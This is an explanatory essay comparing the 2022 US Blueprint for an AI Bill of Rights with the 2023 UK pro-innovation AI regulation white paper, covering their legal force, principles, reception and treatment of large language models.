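# US and UK AI policy before the turn to frontier risk: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the pro-innovation white paper

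## What were the two documents, and when were they written?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint) on 4 October 2022, and the UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. Each document sets out five broad principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in everyday settings such as hiring, lending and medicine, and neither made new law. Within months of the white paper, both governments had turned much of their attention to the dangers of the most capable AI models. The two documents are therefore a useful baseline for what each government took AI policy to be about just before that turn.

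### Two papers without legal force

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is an advisory body inside the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023), Congress created it in 1976 to give the President scientific and technological advice on major federal policies. It also coordinates science policy between agencies and helps with the yearly review of federal research budgets. It does not license products, inspect companies or issue fines, so its publications on AI were only advice unless an agency with legal powers acted on them.

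In the legal disclaimer at the front of the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the text "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The principles did not change or interpret any statute or regulation. They created no right that a citizen could enforce in court, and federal agencies did not have to follow them. They did not limit any lawful activity of the police, the military or the intelligence services, or determine the US position in international negotiations. The title is an odd choice for such a document, since the original Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, is part of the country's highest law.

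The people who began the project had more ambitious ideas about enforcement. In a *WIRED* article published a year before the Blueprint, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021), Eric Lander, then the head of the OSTP, and Alondra Nelson, its deputy director for science and society, called for an AI bill of rights. They suggested that the federal government might refuse to buy software that failed to respect the new rights, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws to fill the gaps. The Blueprint itself did none of these things. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), a White House fact sheet released on the same day as the Blueprint, listed agency actions, some of which could carry legal weight. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms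 in clinical decisions. But a rule like that gets its force from the agency's own statutory powers, which the Blueprint did not expand.

A British white paper has a more clearly defined role in government. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *White Papers*, white papers set out the government's proposals for future legislation so that interested people can comment before ministers introduce a bill. (The OSTP also called the Blueprint a "white paper", but in the looser American sense of an official report.) The cover of the British document bears the conventional phrase "by Command of His Majesty". According to The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, Command Papers come before Parliament nominally at the Sovereign's command but in practice at a minister's.

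This white paper was unusual in proposing almost no legislation. The UK government wanted existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, to apply its principles using the powers they already had. The white paper called the principles non-statutory, meaning that ministers would issue them without Parliament giving them legal force. Ministers expected to add one legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This duty would have affected AI companies only indirectly, and ministers reserved the right to drop the plan if monitoring showed that the system worked without it.

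Neither paper was binding, but the British white paper had more authority. It was official policy, presented to Parliament by a cabinet minister, and a regulator that ignored it would have been expected to explain why. The Blueprint was advice to American agencies, and the office that published it had expressly said it was not government policy.

### The order of events

The release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, divides the period. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates the release to 30 November 2022 and describes the chatbot as the fastest-growing technology product in history. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The British government had published a first outline of its plans before either release, on 18 July 2022, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation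 approach to regulating AI* (2022), called the 2022 policy paper here.

| Date | Event | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2021 | Lander and Nelson call for an AI bill of rights | 418 days before |
| 18 July 2022 | The British government publishes the 2022 policy paper | 135 days before |
| 4 October 2022 | The OSTP publishes the Blueprint | 57 days before |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
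| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 days after |
| 29 March 2023 | The British government publishes the white paper | 119 days after |

The white paper came out seventeen weeks after ChatGPT and fifteen days after GPT-4. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, mentioned recent advances in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in her foreword, and used a chatbot to illustrate how risks vary.

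The white paper kept the basic design of the 2022 policy paper, in which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had proposed to regulate AI by its use, rely on existing regulators, give them a common set of principles and leave those principles without statutory force. The changes were smaller. The white paper reduced the six principles to five by merging safety with security, and it gave central government a larger coordinating role after responses from more than 130 organisations and individuals. It also added a discussion of the kind of model that powers ChatGPT.

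The white paper's timing was partly accidental, because publication was delayed. In July 2022, ministers told Parliament that a full white paper would come later that year (*AI*, 2022, in Hansard, the official record of debates). Had they kept to that plan, it would probably have appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before or after, and could have drawn little or nothing from the public's experience of the chatbot.

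People in government could have known about the technology behind ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, so an earlier date does not by itself show that a document was written without knowledge of it. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, before either the 2022 policy paper or the Blueprint came out. British officials also knew of earlier models of this kind. In the 2022 policy paper, they named three, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and considered the case of a start-up that wanted to use one to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The November release, which OpenAI presented as a research preview, let the public talk to such a model for free.

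### Five terms

In the white paper, the UK government essentially defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a vast quantity of data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One example is GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tuned into ChatGPT.

Large language models are the best-known kind of foundation model. They learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text of their own in reply to a short instruction, or prompt. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is one. It has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An image generator can be a foundation model as well, though in ordinary usage it is not a language model. (The 2022 policy paper's definition was looser on this point and allowed for visual output.)

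Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but has long since fallen behind it. Frontier models can still be unreliable. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of GPT-4's release that it still invented facts, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "still flawed, still limited". Governments adopted the term "frontier AI" only during 2023, so officials in 2022 can't fairly be faulted for not using it, but it is fair to ask whether they addressed the most capable models of the time.

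Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, either because someone misuses AI or because people lose control of it. Misuse would cause a catastrophe if, for example, a terrorist group made a pathogen with a model's help and released it, killing a million people.

Existential risk is narrower, covering only catastrophes that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an AI system far more capable than people permanently escaping human control. The million deaths in the pathogen case would not qualify. The British white paper used the word "existential" without defining it.

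Both governments also wrote a good deal about "safety", a term that readers familiar with later debates can easily misread. The OSTP's examples of unsafe systems included a hospital algorithm that raised false alarms about sepsis. Such safety problems can kill people, but they fall far short of catastrophic risk as defined above.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

Use-based regulation sets rules for what people do with an AI system. The UK government argued, for example, that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Even if the software is nearly identical, the consequences of a mistake differ, and a medical regulator is in a better position to judge them than a central office would be.

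Model-based regulation applies to the model itself, and so to the company that builds it, however the model is later used. One possible trigger is training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. A law might require any developer who exceeds a certain number of operations to report to the government before the model has any customers. British ministers raised an idea of this sort in the white paper as possibly worth considering, and asked for views on it.

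Both governments focused on how technology is used and what effects it has. The British did so explicitly, under the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology". The Blueprint, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), used a two-part test. First, it applied to automated systems, defined broadly enough to include almost any computation that helps to make a decision or otherwise interacts with people, except passive infrastructure such as web hosting. Second, the system had to have the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. A crude scoring formula that decides who gets a flat is therefore in scope. The OSTP reasoned that technical definitions go out of date quickly and that simple tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones. British officials made much the same complaint about rigid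 definitions.

This reasoning seems right for harms like a biased loan decision, because the harm happens at the point of use, a bank can be held responsible, and the model's size hardly matters. It works less well when the danger comes from the model's abilities, wherever it is used. A model that can help someone make a weapon has that ability whether it is deployed in a clothing shop or a hospital, and the person who exploits it is unlikely to be a customer of any regulated business. A regulator who waits for a use before acting may therefore act only after a catastrophe.

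Model-based rules also have drawbacks, which British ministers recognised. They argued that placing too much responsibility on foundation model developers, on the ground that third parties might use the models in many ways, would hamper innovation. They also thought that compute could become a less useful guide to who holds powerful models if development became more open-source, meaning that developers let others freely copy and modify their work. These are serious objections, but they concern how to write a rule about models more than whether catastrophic risk needs one.

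### Measuring how far a government has moved

Governments talk about new risks long before they act on them, so it helps to separate three steps. A government makes a statement when it names a risk in a speech or policy paper. It creates an institution when it funds a body to address that risk. It imposes a duty when it binds AI developers by law, through a statute or existing legal powers. The British suggestion about compute was only a statement, because ministers wrote of possible "statutory reporting requirements" but no company had to report anything as a result.

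The steps don't have to happen in order, and each can be reversed. A new minister can stop mentioning a risk overnight. Closing an institution takes more effort, and repealing a statute generally requires a vote in the legislature.

How fast each government responded depends on the date from which the days are counted. Counting from each document's publication shows how quickly a government moved beyond its own position. The count can also start at ChatGPT's release, to show how quickly each government reacted to an event that both saw on the same day. If Washington and London had both taken the same step on 1 June 2023, each would have taken 183 days from ChatGPT's release. Counting from publication, London would have taken 64 days and Washington 240, so London would look almost four times as fast only because its white paper came out later. If London's count started instead at the 2022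 policy paper, which settled the white paper's design, London would have taken 318 days and would look slower than Washington.

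## What did the Blueprint ask of AI systems?

The Blueprint is 73 pages long, but its five principles take up only three pages. Most of the rest is a technical companion in which the OSTP explained why each principle mattered, what organisations should do to meet it, and who was already doing something similar.

### Which systems were in scope

The Blueprint covered only systems that met both parts of its scope test. The first part covered any automated system, which the OSTP defined broadly enough to include ordinary statistics and software that only collects data. The definition excluded only passive infrastructure, such as data storage.

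Under the second part, the system had to be able to meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to critical resources. Rights included free speech, voting and privacy. Opportunities meant fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs. Critical resources included healthcare, government benefits and truthful information about goods.

At a company that screens tenants for landlords, the program that scores applicants passes both parts of the Blueprint's test. Servers that only store the company's files fail the first part, which requires an automated system. Software that picks music for the lobby passes the first part, because it interacts with people, but fails the second, because nobody's housing depends on it. The Blueprint's definition of an automated system covers almost any software that does more than sit in the background, so the second part excludes most of the software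 that fails the test.

Even so, the Blueprint's scope was very wide. It counted safety among the critical resources, and its examples included electrical grid controls and traffic control systems as well as hiring tools and credit scores. It also covered systems "that may not yet exist". A general-purpose chatbot would probably have been covered wherever people relied on it for medical or financial information. The chatbots that the Blueprint mentioned were customer-service programs, which it cited as a good example because they passed complicated requests to human staff.

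The Blueprint asked organisations to match their precautions to the likely harm, but set no fixed tiers of risk. It asked them to consider harm to communities as well as to individuals, since a policing algorithm, for example, can damage a neighbourhood in ways that no single resident could easily prove.

### The five principles

The OSTP wrote the principles as promises to "you", a member of the public, but left most of the work of keeping them to whoever designs, develops or deploys a system.

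The Blueprint first promises protection from unsafe or ineffective systems, and many of its examples here are products that worked badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a proprietary model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to an independent study cited in the Blueprint, the model performed worse than its designer claimed, and its false alarms caused "alert fatigue", in which staff become so used to warnings that they stop responding. In another case, a company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to assess whether drivers were driving safely. The system penalised them when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. The Blueprint also counts deliberate abuse as a safety problem, including apps that generate fake nude images of real people and stalkers' use of tracking devices.

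The second principle is about algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified treatment or effects, intended or not, that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. One widely used healthcare algorithm, meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, estimated their future needs from the cost of their past treatment. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on similarly ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Past cost was a proxy for race, meaning a measure that stands in for race because the two are correlated. The OSTP asked developers to search for proxies, to test for disparities before and after deployment, and to choose the version of a system with the least adverse impact.

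The data privacy principle asked organisations to collect only what they strictly needed for a specific purpose, and to rely on consent only where people could give it meaningfully. The OSTP described breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea that sent usage data to insurers, who might then refuse to pay for the machine. The patients had not known that anyone except their doctor would see the data. The OSTP wanted no continuous surveillance in workplaces or public schools. It also wanted people who withdrew consent to be able to have their data removed, even from machine learning models built with it, to the extent the law allowed. Removal would be hard with a large neural network, because training blends the influence of all the data together.

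Under the Blueprint's fourth principle, notice and explanation, people should know when an automated system is affecting them and get an accurate account of why it produced its result. The example is a predictive policing system said to identify the people most likely to commit gun violence or fall victim to it, based on their social ties to gang members, their criminal histories and other factors. People ended up on a watch list with no explanation of how the system had reached its conclusions. For high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, the Blueprint called for "only fully transparent models", whose full behaviour someone could explain in advance. Taken literally, this would rule out large neural networks in those settings, since nobody can explain their behaviour that completely.

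The last principle is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system for a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person who can fix mistakes. In the OSTP's example, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system. Having a human involved was therefore not enough, and the OSTP asked that reviewers have the power to reverse decisions and be trained against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It also asked that no system intervene directly in sentencing or medical care without human consideration.

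### How a developer was to show that a system was safe

The companion's chapter on safe and effective systems is the closest the Blueprint comes to an engineering procedure. The first step is for developers to consult early with the communities that a system will affect, experts in the relevant field and civil rights specialists. They should then record the concerns they hear and reconsider the system in response. Companies could keep these conversations confidential before a product launch.

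The Blueprint next calls for testing under conditions as close as possible to those of real use, with both automated and human checks. A new setting might require new tests. The developer should then compare the results with the procedure the system would replace, and treat existing human performance as the minimum before deployment and for as long as the system runs. Suppose that nurses using existing methods catch 80 of every 100 cases of sepsis in time. A model that catches 70 should not go into use, and one that catches 85 at first but only 75 two years later no longer meets the minimum. This is a sensible standard for a tool with one job, but it is less useful where human decisions are already poor, or where the system does something that people have never done.

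The Blueprint also asked developers to identify risks before deployment and keep looking for them afterwards, including risks to people who never use the system and risks from deliberate misuse. Developers were to give the biggest risks the most attention. The Blueprint said that nobody should build a system intended to violate people's safety, and that nobody should use one that did so unintentionally until the developer had dealt with the problem. This procedure could in principle have extended to much larger dangers, although the Blueprint did not mention catastrophic risk.

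Monitoring should then continue for the system's whole life. The organisation should measure how accurate the system's predictions are, rather than rely on its operators' opinion of them, and should be able to return to an earlier version that worked. Someone senior enough to order a rollback should be responsible. Developers should also keep track of data that comes from other algorithms, because it can create feedback loops. The OSTP gave the example of an algorithm that repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, including some that did not have the most crime. Police made arrests there, and the arrest data led the algorithm to send them back.

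The Blueprint called for outside evaluators, including researchers, journalists, ethics boards, inspectors general and auditors, to have unfiltered access to the deployment-ready version of a system, in time to evaluate it. The developer should not be able to revoke that access without a reasonable and verified justification. Otherwise, a company could influence what evaluators were willing to publish by shutting out those who criticized it. The access was still subject to privacy, security and intellectual property law, which would have left companies some room to refuse.

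The Blueprint also asked developers and users of AI systems to publish regular reports in plain language and in machine-readable form. The reports should cover the system's data, goals, known risks and test results, including error rates for different demographic groups, and the results of consultation and independent evaluation. An organisation that could not make a report public should give the information to an oversight body. The Blueprint allowed for a decision at any stage not to deploy the system, or to withdraw it.

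The Blueprint's obvious weakness is that it left developers to decide whether to release a system. The OSTP cited car safety as proof that strong regulation and innovation can coexist, but the American car safety regulator enforces standards that manufacturers have to meet. The Blueprint set no binding standards. A company that tested its sepsis model, found it worse than nurses and sold it anyway would have ignored the OSTP's advice, but it would have broken the law only if some other rule applied.

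### Exceptions for police and security agencies

The Blueprint was non-binding and placed no limits on lawful police, national security or intelligence work, although several of its most serious examples came from policing. The OSTP accepted that police might need to modify or omit notice to protect their sources and methods. Defence and national security bodies were to follow their own AI ethics principles, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". The OSTP also accepted that some of the Blueprint's principles might not suit some government uses at all.

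Those agencies were still subject to the courts and privacy law, and many civilian uses of AI by federal agencies came under Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which set nine principles for trustworthy AI but excluded national security and defence. The OSTP noted that the Constitution, civil rights laws and medical device rules already required some of the Blueprint's protections, while others would need new laws or policies, but it took no position on any particular bill.

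### Who shaped the document

The OSTP spent a year consulting the public, companies, researchers and other parts of government. It held six panel discussions, each with a partner organisation, mostly think tanks and advocacy groups: the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for American Progress, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, New America and the German Marshall Fund. The panels covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunities and civil justice, AI and democratic values, social welfare, and healthcare.

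Several panellists had produced evidence cited in the Blueprint's endnotes. Ziad Obermeyer, who spoke about healthcare, co-wrote the study of the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. Kristian Lum, on the criminal justice panel, had co-written research on predictive policing. Surya Mattu, a data journalist on the consumer panel, had worked on an investigation of crime prediction software. Panellists from industry included the heads of ID.me, an identity verification company, and Pymetrics, which made hiring software. But people who had documented existing harms were well represented, which probably helps explain why the Blueprint's examples are so concrete and so often about decisions on jobs, benefits and policing.

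The OSTP issued one formal request for information, on biometric technologies such as facial recognition. It received 130 responses, from companies such as Clearview AI and Palantir as well as civil liberties groups and public defenders. Two listening sessions on the same subject attracted about 300 people. The OSTP also set up an email address for comments on AI in general.

The appendix also lists more than fifty organisations that took part in meetings with the OSTP. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind, the London frontier laboratory owned by Google's parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are not on the list, but it may be incomplete, because the OSTP wrote only that participants "included" these organisations. The list shows that the OSTP was in contact with at least one company at the frontier. It doesn't show whether anyone at the meetings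 discussed how the most capable models were likely to develop, because some meetings only provided general background and the list has no record of who discussed what.

### The agency actions

More than a dozen agency actions accompanied the Blueprint. The White House's *FACT SHEET* lists enforcement of existing law alongside proposed rules, guidance and promises. The Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of a requirement that employers report certain surveillance of workers who organise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. This requirement is close to the Blueprint's fourth principle but is legally binding.

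Other actions were at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, was exploring rules on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. The housing department promised guidance on tenant-screening algorithms, and the education department promised recommendations for schools. The administration also said it would develop a policy on how federal agencies buy and use AI.

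Some of these actions predate the Blueprint and cannot be credited to it. The CFPB took its position on credit decisions in May 2022, and guidance on hiring algorithms and disability discrimination came out the same month. In the launch statement, OSTP officials Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer called the actions "only a down payment" on a longer process of changing how the government designs, uses and regulates automated systems.

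### How people received it

Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the Blueprint. The Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Issues Statement on Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2022) applauded the administration for principles against algorithmic bias. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* (2022), the group's president, Maya Wiley, wrote that the principles could help establish "rules of the road". In EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), its director, Alan Butler, spoke of a "significant step" but added that the White House now had to put the principles into practice. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022), published thirteen days after the Blueprint, collects similar endorsements. The praise is weaker evidence than it looks, because EPIC had co-hosted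 a panel and the Leadership Conference was listed among the organisations that had met the OSTP.

The most common complaint was about enforcement. Common Dreams (2022) quoted WIRED's Khari Johnson, who called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech", and Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* made a similar criticism. In *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the law firm Arnold & Porter suggested that the OSTP may have been cautious because the administration recognised how hard it would be to get legislation through the next Congress.

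Officials replied that enforcement would come sector by sector. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*, they expected the health department to deal with AI in healthcare, for example, and the housing department to investigate discrimination in house prices. This answer is reasonable for lenders and landlords, which already have regulators, but weaker for the large technology companies that Johnson had in mind. Of the agency actions, the Federal Trade Commission's possible rules seemed the most likely to reach those companies broadly, but the Commission had not yet decided what to propose.

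Other critics objected to how the Blueprint treated the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the Blueprint but wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs" for law enforcement and national security. The Nexus of Privacy's round-up of reactions, *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, quoted the civil rights group Upturn's worry that the disclaimer implied a "softer set of rules" for these agencies. The Brookings Institution's *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights* argued that the OSTP had missed a major opportunity by carving out law enforcement. That overstates the exception a little, because the OSTP expressly listed predictive policing and real-time facial recognition among the systems in scope. Upturn's description is more accurate, because the principles covered the police but gave them more room to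 deviate.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2022), a New York privacy and civil rights group, argued in a press release on launch day that the US needed broad bans on technologies such as facial recognition, and that the Blueprint made their abuse seem normal. Other critics, cited by The Nexus of Privacy, noted that the OSTP warned against "unchecked" and "continuous" surveillance. A company selling microphones that detect gunshots could argue that its product was neither, since it is supposed to respond only when someone fires a gun. The OSTP did oppose some practices, such as continuously monitoring workers, but it did not call for a general ban on facial recognition.

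Business groups thought that the OSTP had asked for too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, complained in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar OSTP on Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that the definition of an automated system was too broad, that the OSTP had confused data privacy with AI, and that the process had not been open enough. On the last point, the Chamber was right that the only formal request for information had been about biometrics, but it had responded to that request and is listed among the organisations that met the OSTP.

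The Chamber also called independent evaluation "pointless" while there were no agreed standards for auditing AI systems. The lack of standards was a real problem, and the OSTP had presented its own expectations as a starting point for developing them. But evaluators can sometimes find a serious fault without an agreed standard. The researchers who studied the sepsis model did so by comparing its performance with its designer's claims. The Chamber quoted the demand for "unfiltered access" but didn't mention that the OSTP had made access subject to privacy, security and intellectual property law.

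Objections from Congress centred on conflicts between the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Congress had ordered from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST had spent longer drafting its guidance than the OSTP had spent on the Blueprint. On 19 January 2023, a week before NIST released the framework, two Republican House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to the OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*, they argued that the two documents conflicted on basic matters such as the definition of AI. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* reports that they also compared the OSTP's process unfavourably with NIST's, which had included workshops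 and several drafts published for comment.

In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Nelson (2023) called the Blueprint and the framework complementary and said that the Blueprint addressed "one critical category of risks", namely threats to the public's rights. According to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*, Prabhakar later wrote to the chairmen that the documents did not contradict each other, since the Blueprint did not define AI and instead used the broader idea of automated systems. She was right about the text, but a company that wanted to follow both documents still had to work out two different scopes. This probably made little practical difference while both remained voluntary. Nicole Foster, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop much the same,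 adding that definitions would matter a great deal once there were binding rules or legal liability.

An expert whom FedScoop did not name made the more basic criticism that the OSTP had failed to distinguish companies that create AI systems from companies that deploy them. The Blueprint did ask for notices identifying both the designer of each component and the organisation using the system. But it usually addressed "designers, developers, and deployers" together, without saying which of them should do what. If a hospital buys a sepsis model that fails, the Blueprint gives little help in deciding whether the hospital or the model's designer should have caught the fault.

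## What did the white paper propose, and how did it treat large language models?

The white paper relied on existing regulators, an approach that suited products with an obvious regulator, such as medical devices, much better than it suited large language models. Ministers partly admitted this, but chose to monitor these models for the time being and ask the public what else might work.

### What counted as AI

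The 2022 policy paper from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport rejected two approaches to defining AI. The department thought a fairly fixed definition, like the one in the European Union's draft AI law, would miss some of AI's applications and could hinder innovation. Having no definition would have been flexible, but companies might not have known whether the rules applied to them, and judges might have ended up drawing the boundaries case by case.

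The white paper kept officials' earlier description of AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system learns by finding patterns in data, often ones that people can't easily see, and may come to draw kinds of conclusions that its programmers did not plan. An autonomous system can make decisions without anyone intending the particular outcome or supervising throughout. Both characteristics create legal difficulties, because adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a result and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible. Regulators could write more detailed definitions for their own sectors.

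This description is narrower than the Blueprint's idea of an automated system. The Blueprint covers a formula with hand-chosen weights that a landlord uses to score applicants, but the British description does not, because the formula has not learned from data. Equality and data protection law would still apply to it. The UK government wrote that large language models were within scope because they are both adaptable and autonomous.

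### Five principles and no new regulator

Under the first principle, safety, security and robustness, systems should work reliably, and someone should keep checking them for risks throughout their life. Under appropriate transparency and explainability, people should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, as far as the technology allows, how the AI reaches decisions. Fairness means that systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Accountability and governance means having clear lines of responsibility along the supply chain. Under contestability and redress, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision where appropriate.

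Merging safety with security changed little, but some of the other rewording since 2022 was more substantial. In 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had written that legal liability for what an AI system does must always rest with an identifiable person or company. By March 2023, ministers thought it too soon to decide how to divide liability. The 2022 text also said that regulators might ban unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal where someone has the right to challenge the reasoning behind an accusation. The 2023 version called only for a level of explainability that suited the context and was achievable with current technology.

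Each regulator was to interpret the principles for its own field and publish guidance, jointly with others where their responsibilities overlapped. It could decide that a principle had little relevance to its sector. It would point companies to technical standards (voluntary specifications agreed by industry bodies) and to assurance techniques such as audits and impact assessments. The Ministry of Defence already had its own AI principles, and ministers said they would consider exemptions for regulators in areas such as national security.

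Ministers expected to add a duty of "due regard" later. It would have required regulators to show that they had taken the principles into account, but a regulator could still have concluded that its sector needed no action.

The UK government chose to start without legislation partly because ministers feared that early rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and make it harder to respond to later advances. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in a review that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation. Regulators had also told ministers that failing to use AI can be a risk, since a hospital that doesn't use a good diagnostic tool may harm patients. Ministers also argued that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of bodies that already knew their sectors.

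### A recruiter and an insurer

The white paper uses fictional companies to show how its proposals would work. One, Good AI Recruitment Limited, sells software that shortlists candidates from their application forms. The software may discriminate against groups that employers have tended to pass over.

Under the framework, central government would first issue the principles and encourage three bodies to work together: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which oversees equality law; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the inspectorate for employment agencies. The three bodies could then publish joint guidance on what information the company should provide, how it should check its suppliers and look for bias, and how candidates could complain. The company would follow the guidance, perhaps using an international standard on measuring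 bias. Central government would monitor whether the arrangement reduced risks without holding back innovation.

If the company ignores the guidance and a woman rejected by the software suspects discrimination, the principles don't help her directly, because they aren't legally binding. She has to rely on equality law or data protection law, as she would have before the white paper. The ICO can fine a company for breaking data protection law, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledged in 2022 that the EHRC can't fine one for breaking equality law. She also needs evidence of how the software treated her, and the transparency principle gives her no new right to it.

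The framework does more for another of the fictional companies, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which has delayed an algorithm for setting premiums because it can't work out which rules apply. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law could all be relevant. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would join the ICO and the EHRC in writing guidance, and they might supply template risk assessments. Joint guidance would help a company that wants to obey the law but finds it confusing, though it would do little for someone harmed by a careless company.

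### The central functions

In 2022, officials had envisaged only light coordination, building on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which four regulators discuss shared problems. Respondents wanted more coordination, and the white paper set out seven central functions. The government would evaluate the framework, help regulators apply the principles consistently, assess risks across the economy, support innovators, educate businesses and the public, watch for new developments, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad.

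Of these, risk assessment was the most important for dangers that no regulator covered. A central team would keep a register of AI risks, decide which ones deserved attention and check whether any regulator was responsible for them. If none was, the team would suggest a remedy, such as extending a regulator's remit. The team's scope was broad enough to include existential risk, at least in principle. But it could only advise and would have had no power to give developers orders. If a remedy needed new law, Parliament would have had to pass it.

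Such a gap had already arisen with self-driving cars. British road safety law relies largely on licensing human drivers, which does not work when software does the driving. No regulator could solve this alone, so central government had to develop new policy. Ministers cited this as an example of the work the central functions would do more systematically.

The timetable was slow for such a fast-changing technology. Ministers planned to issue the principles within six months of publication and to agree partnerships for delivering the first central functions within a year. They planned to deliver a complete first version of the functions, and a draft of the risk register, a year or more after publication. The white paper set out no budget for this work, and ministers left open whether an independent body might later take over the functions from government.

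### Why language models did not fit

The 2022 policy paper treated language models mainly as components of other companies' products. In one example, officials expected a start-up that wanted to sell legal, financial and medical advice to get clear rules from the relevant regulators, but they did not discuss what the maker of the underlying model should do. The example was also too optimistic about how far regulators' rules would reach. The UK government pointed out in a footnote to the white paper that regulators oversee only six specific legal activities, so an AI system could write wills or contracts without oversight from any legal regulator.

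The white paper discusses the models themselves in section 3.3.3, which has seven paragraphs and a case study. Ministers described foundation models as potentially transformative, and said researchers disagreed about how they worked, what risks they posed and even how much they could do. A few organisations made the models, and many more built products on them. Some developers kept close control of their models, while others released them openly, which widened access but could cause harm without adequate safeguards. Ministers promised to work closely with researchers, and noted that developers were trying to build "alignment theory" into their models, meaning ideas about how to make AI systems do what people intend.

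Case study 3.9 is about large language models. They can write software and stories, but also produce false statements that look highly credible. A fault in one model could quickly affect every product adapted from it. Regulators might issue guidance or requirements for both developers and the companies using the models, for example on disclosing training data. But ministers conceded that language models were unlikely to be directly "caught" within any single regulator's remit.

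Most regulators' remits cover a sector or a kind of harm. If a developer supplies one model to a maker of medical software, a bank and an online clothing shop, the medicines regulator can examine the medical product, the FCA can examine the bank's, and the ICO can ask how the developer handled personal data. But none of these bodies is responsible for the model as a whole, even if it has a fault that affects all three customers, and the clothing shop may have no sector regulator.

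In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), Roberts, Babuta and colleagues doubted that even a well-resourced central team could coordinate so many regulators over general-purpose systems. If regulators interpreted the principles differently, companies might look for the regulator that was easiest to satisfy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that many regulators look at technology only when someone sells or uses it, so they may struggle to reach the developer who is best placed to fix a fault.

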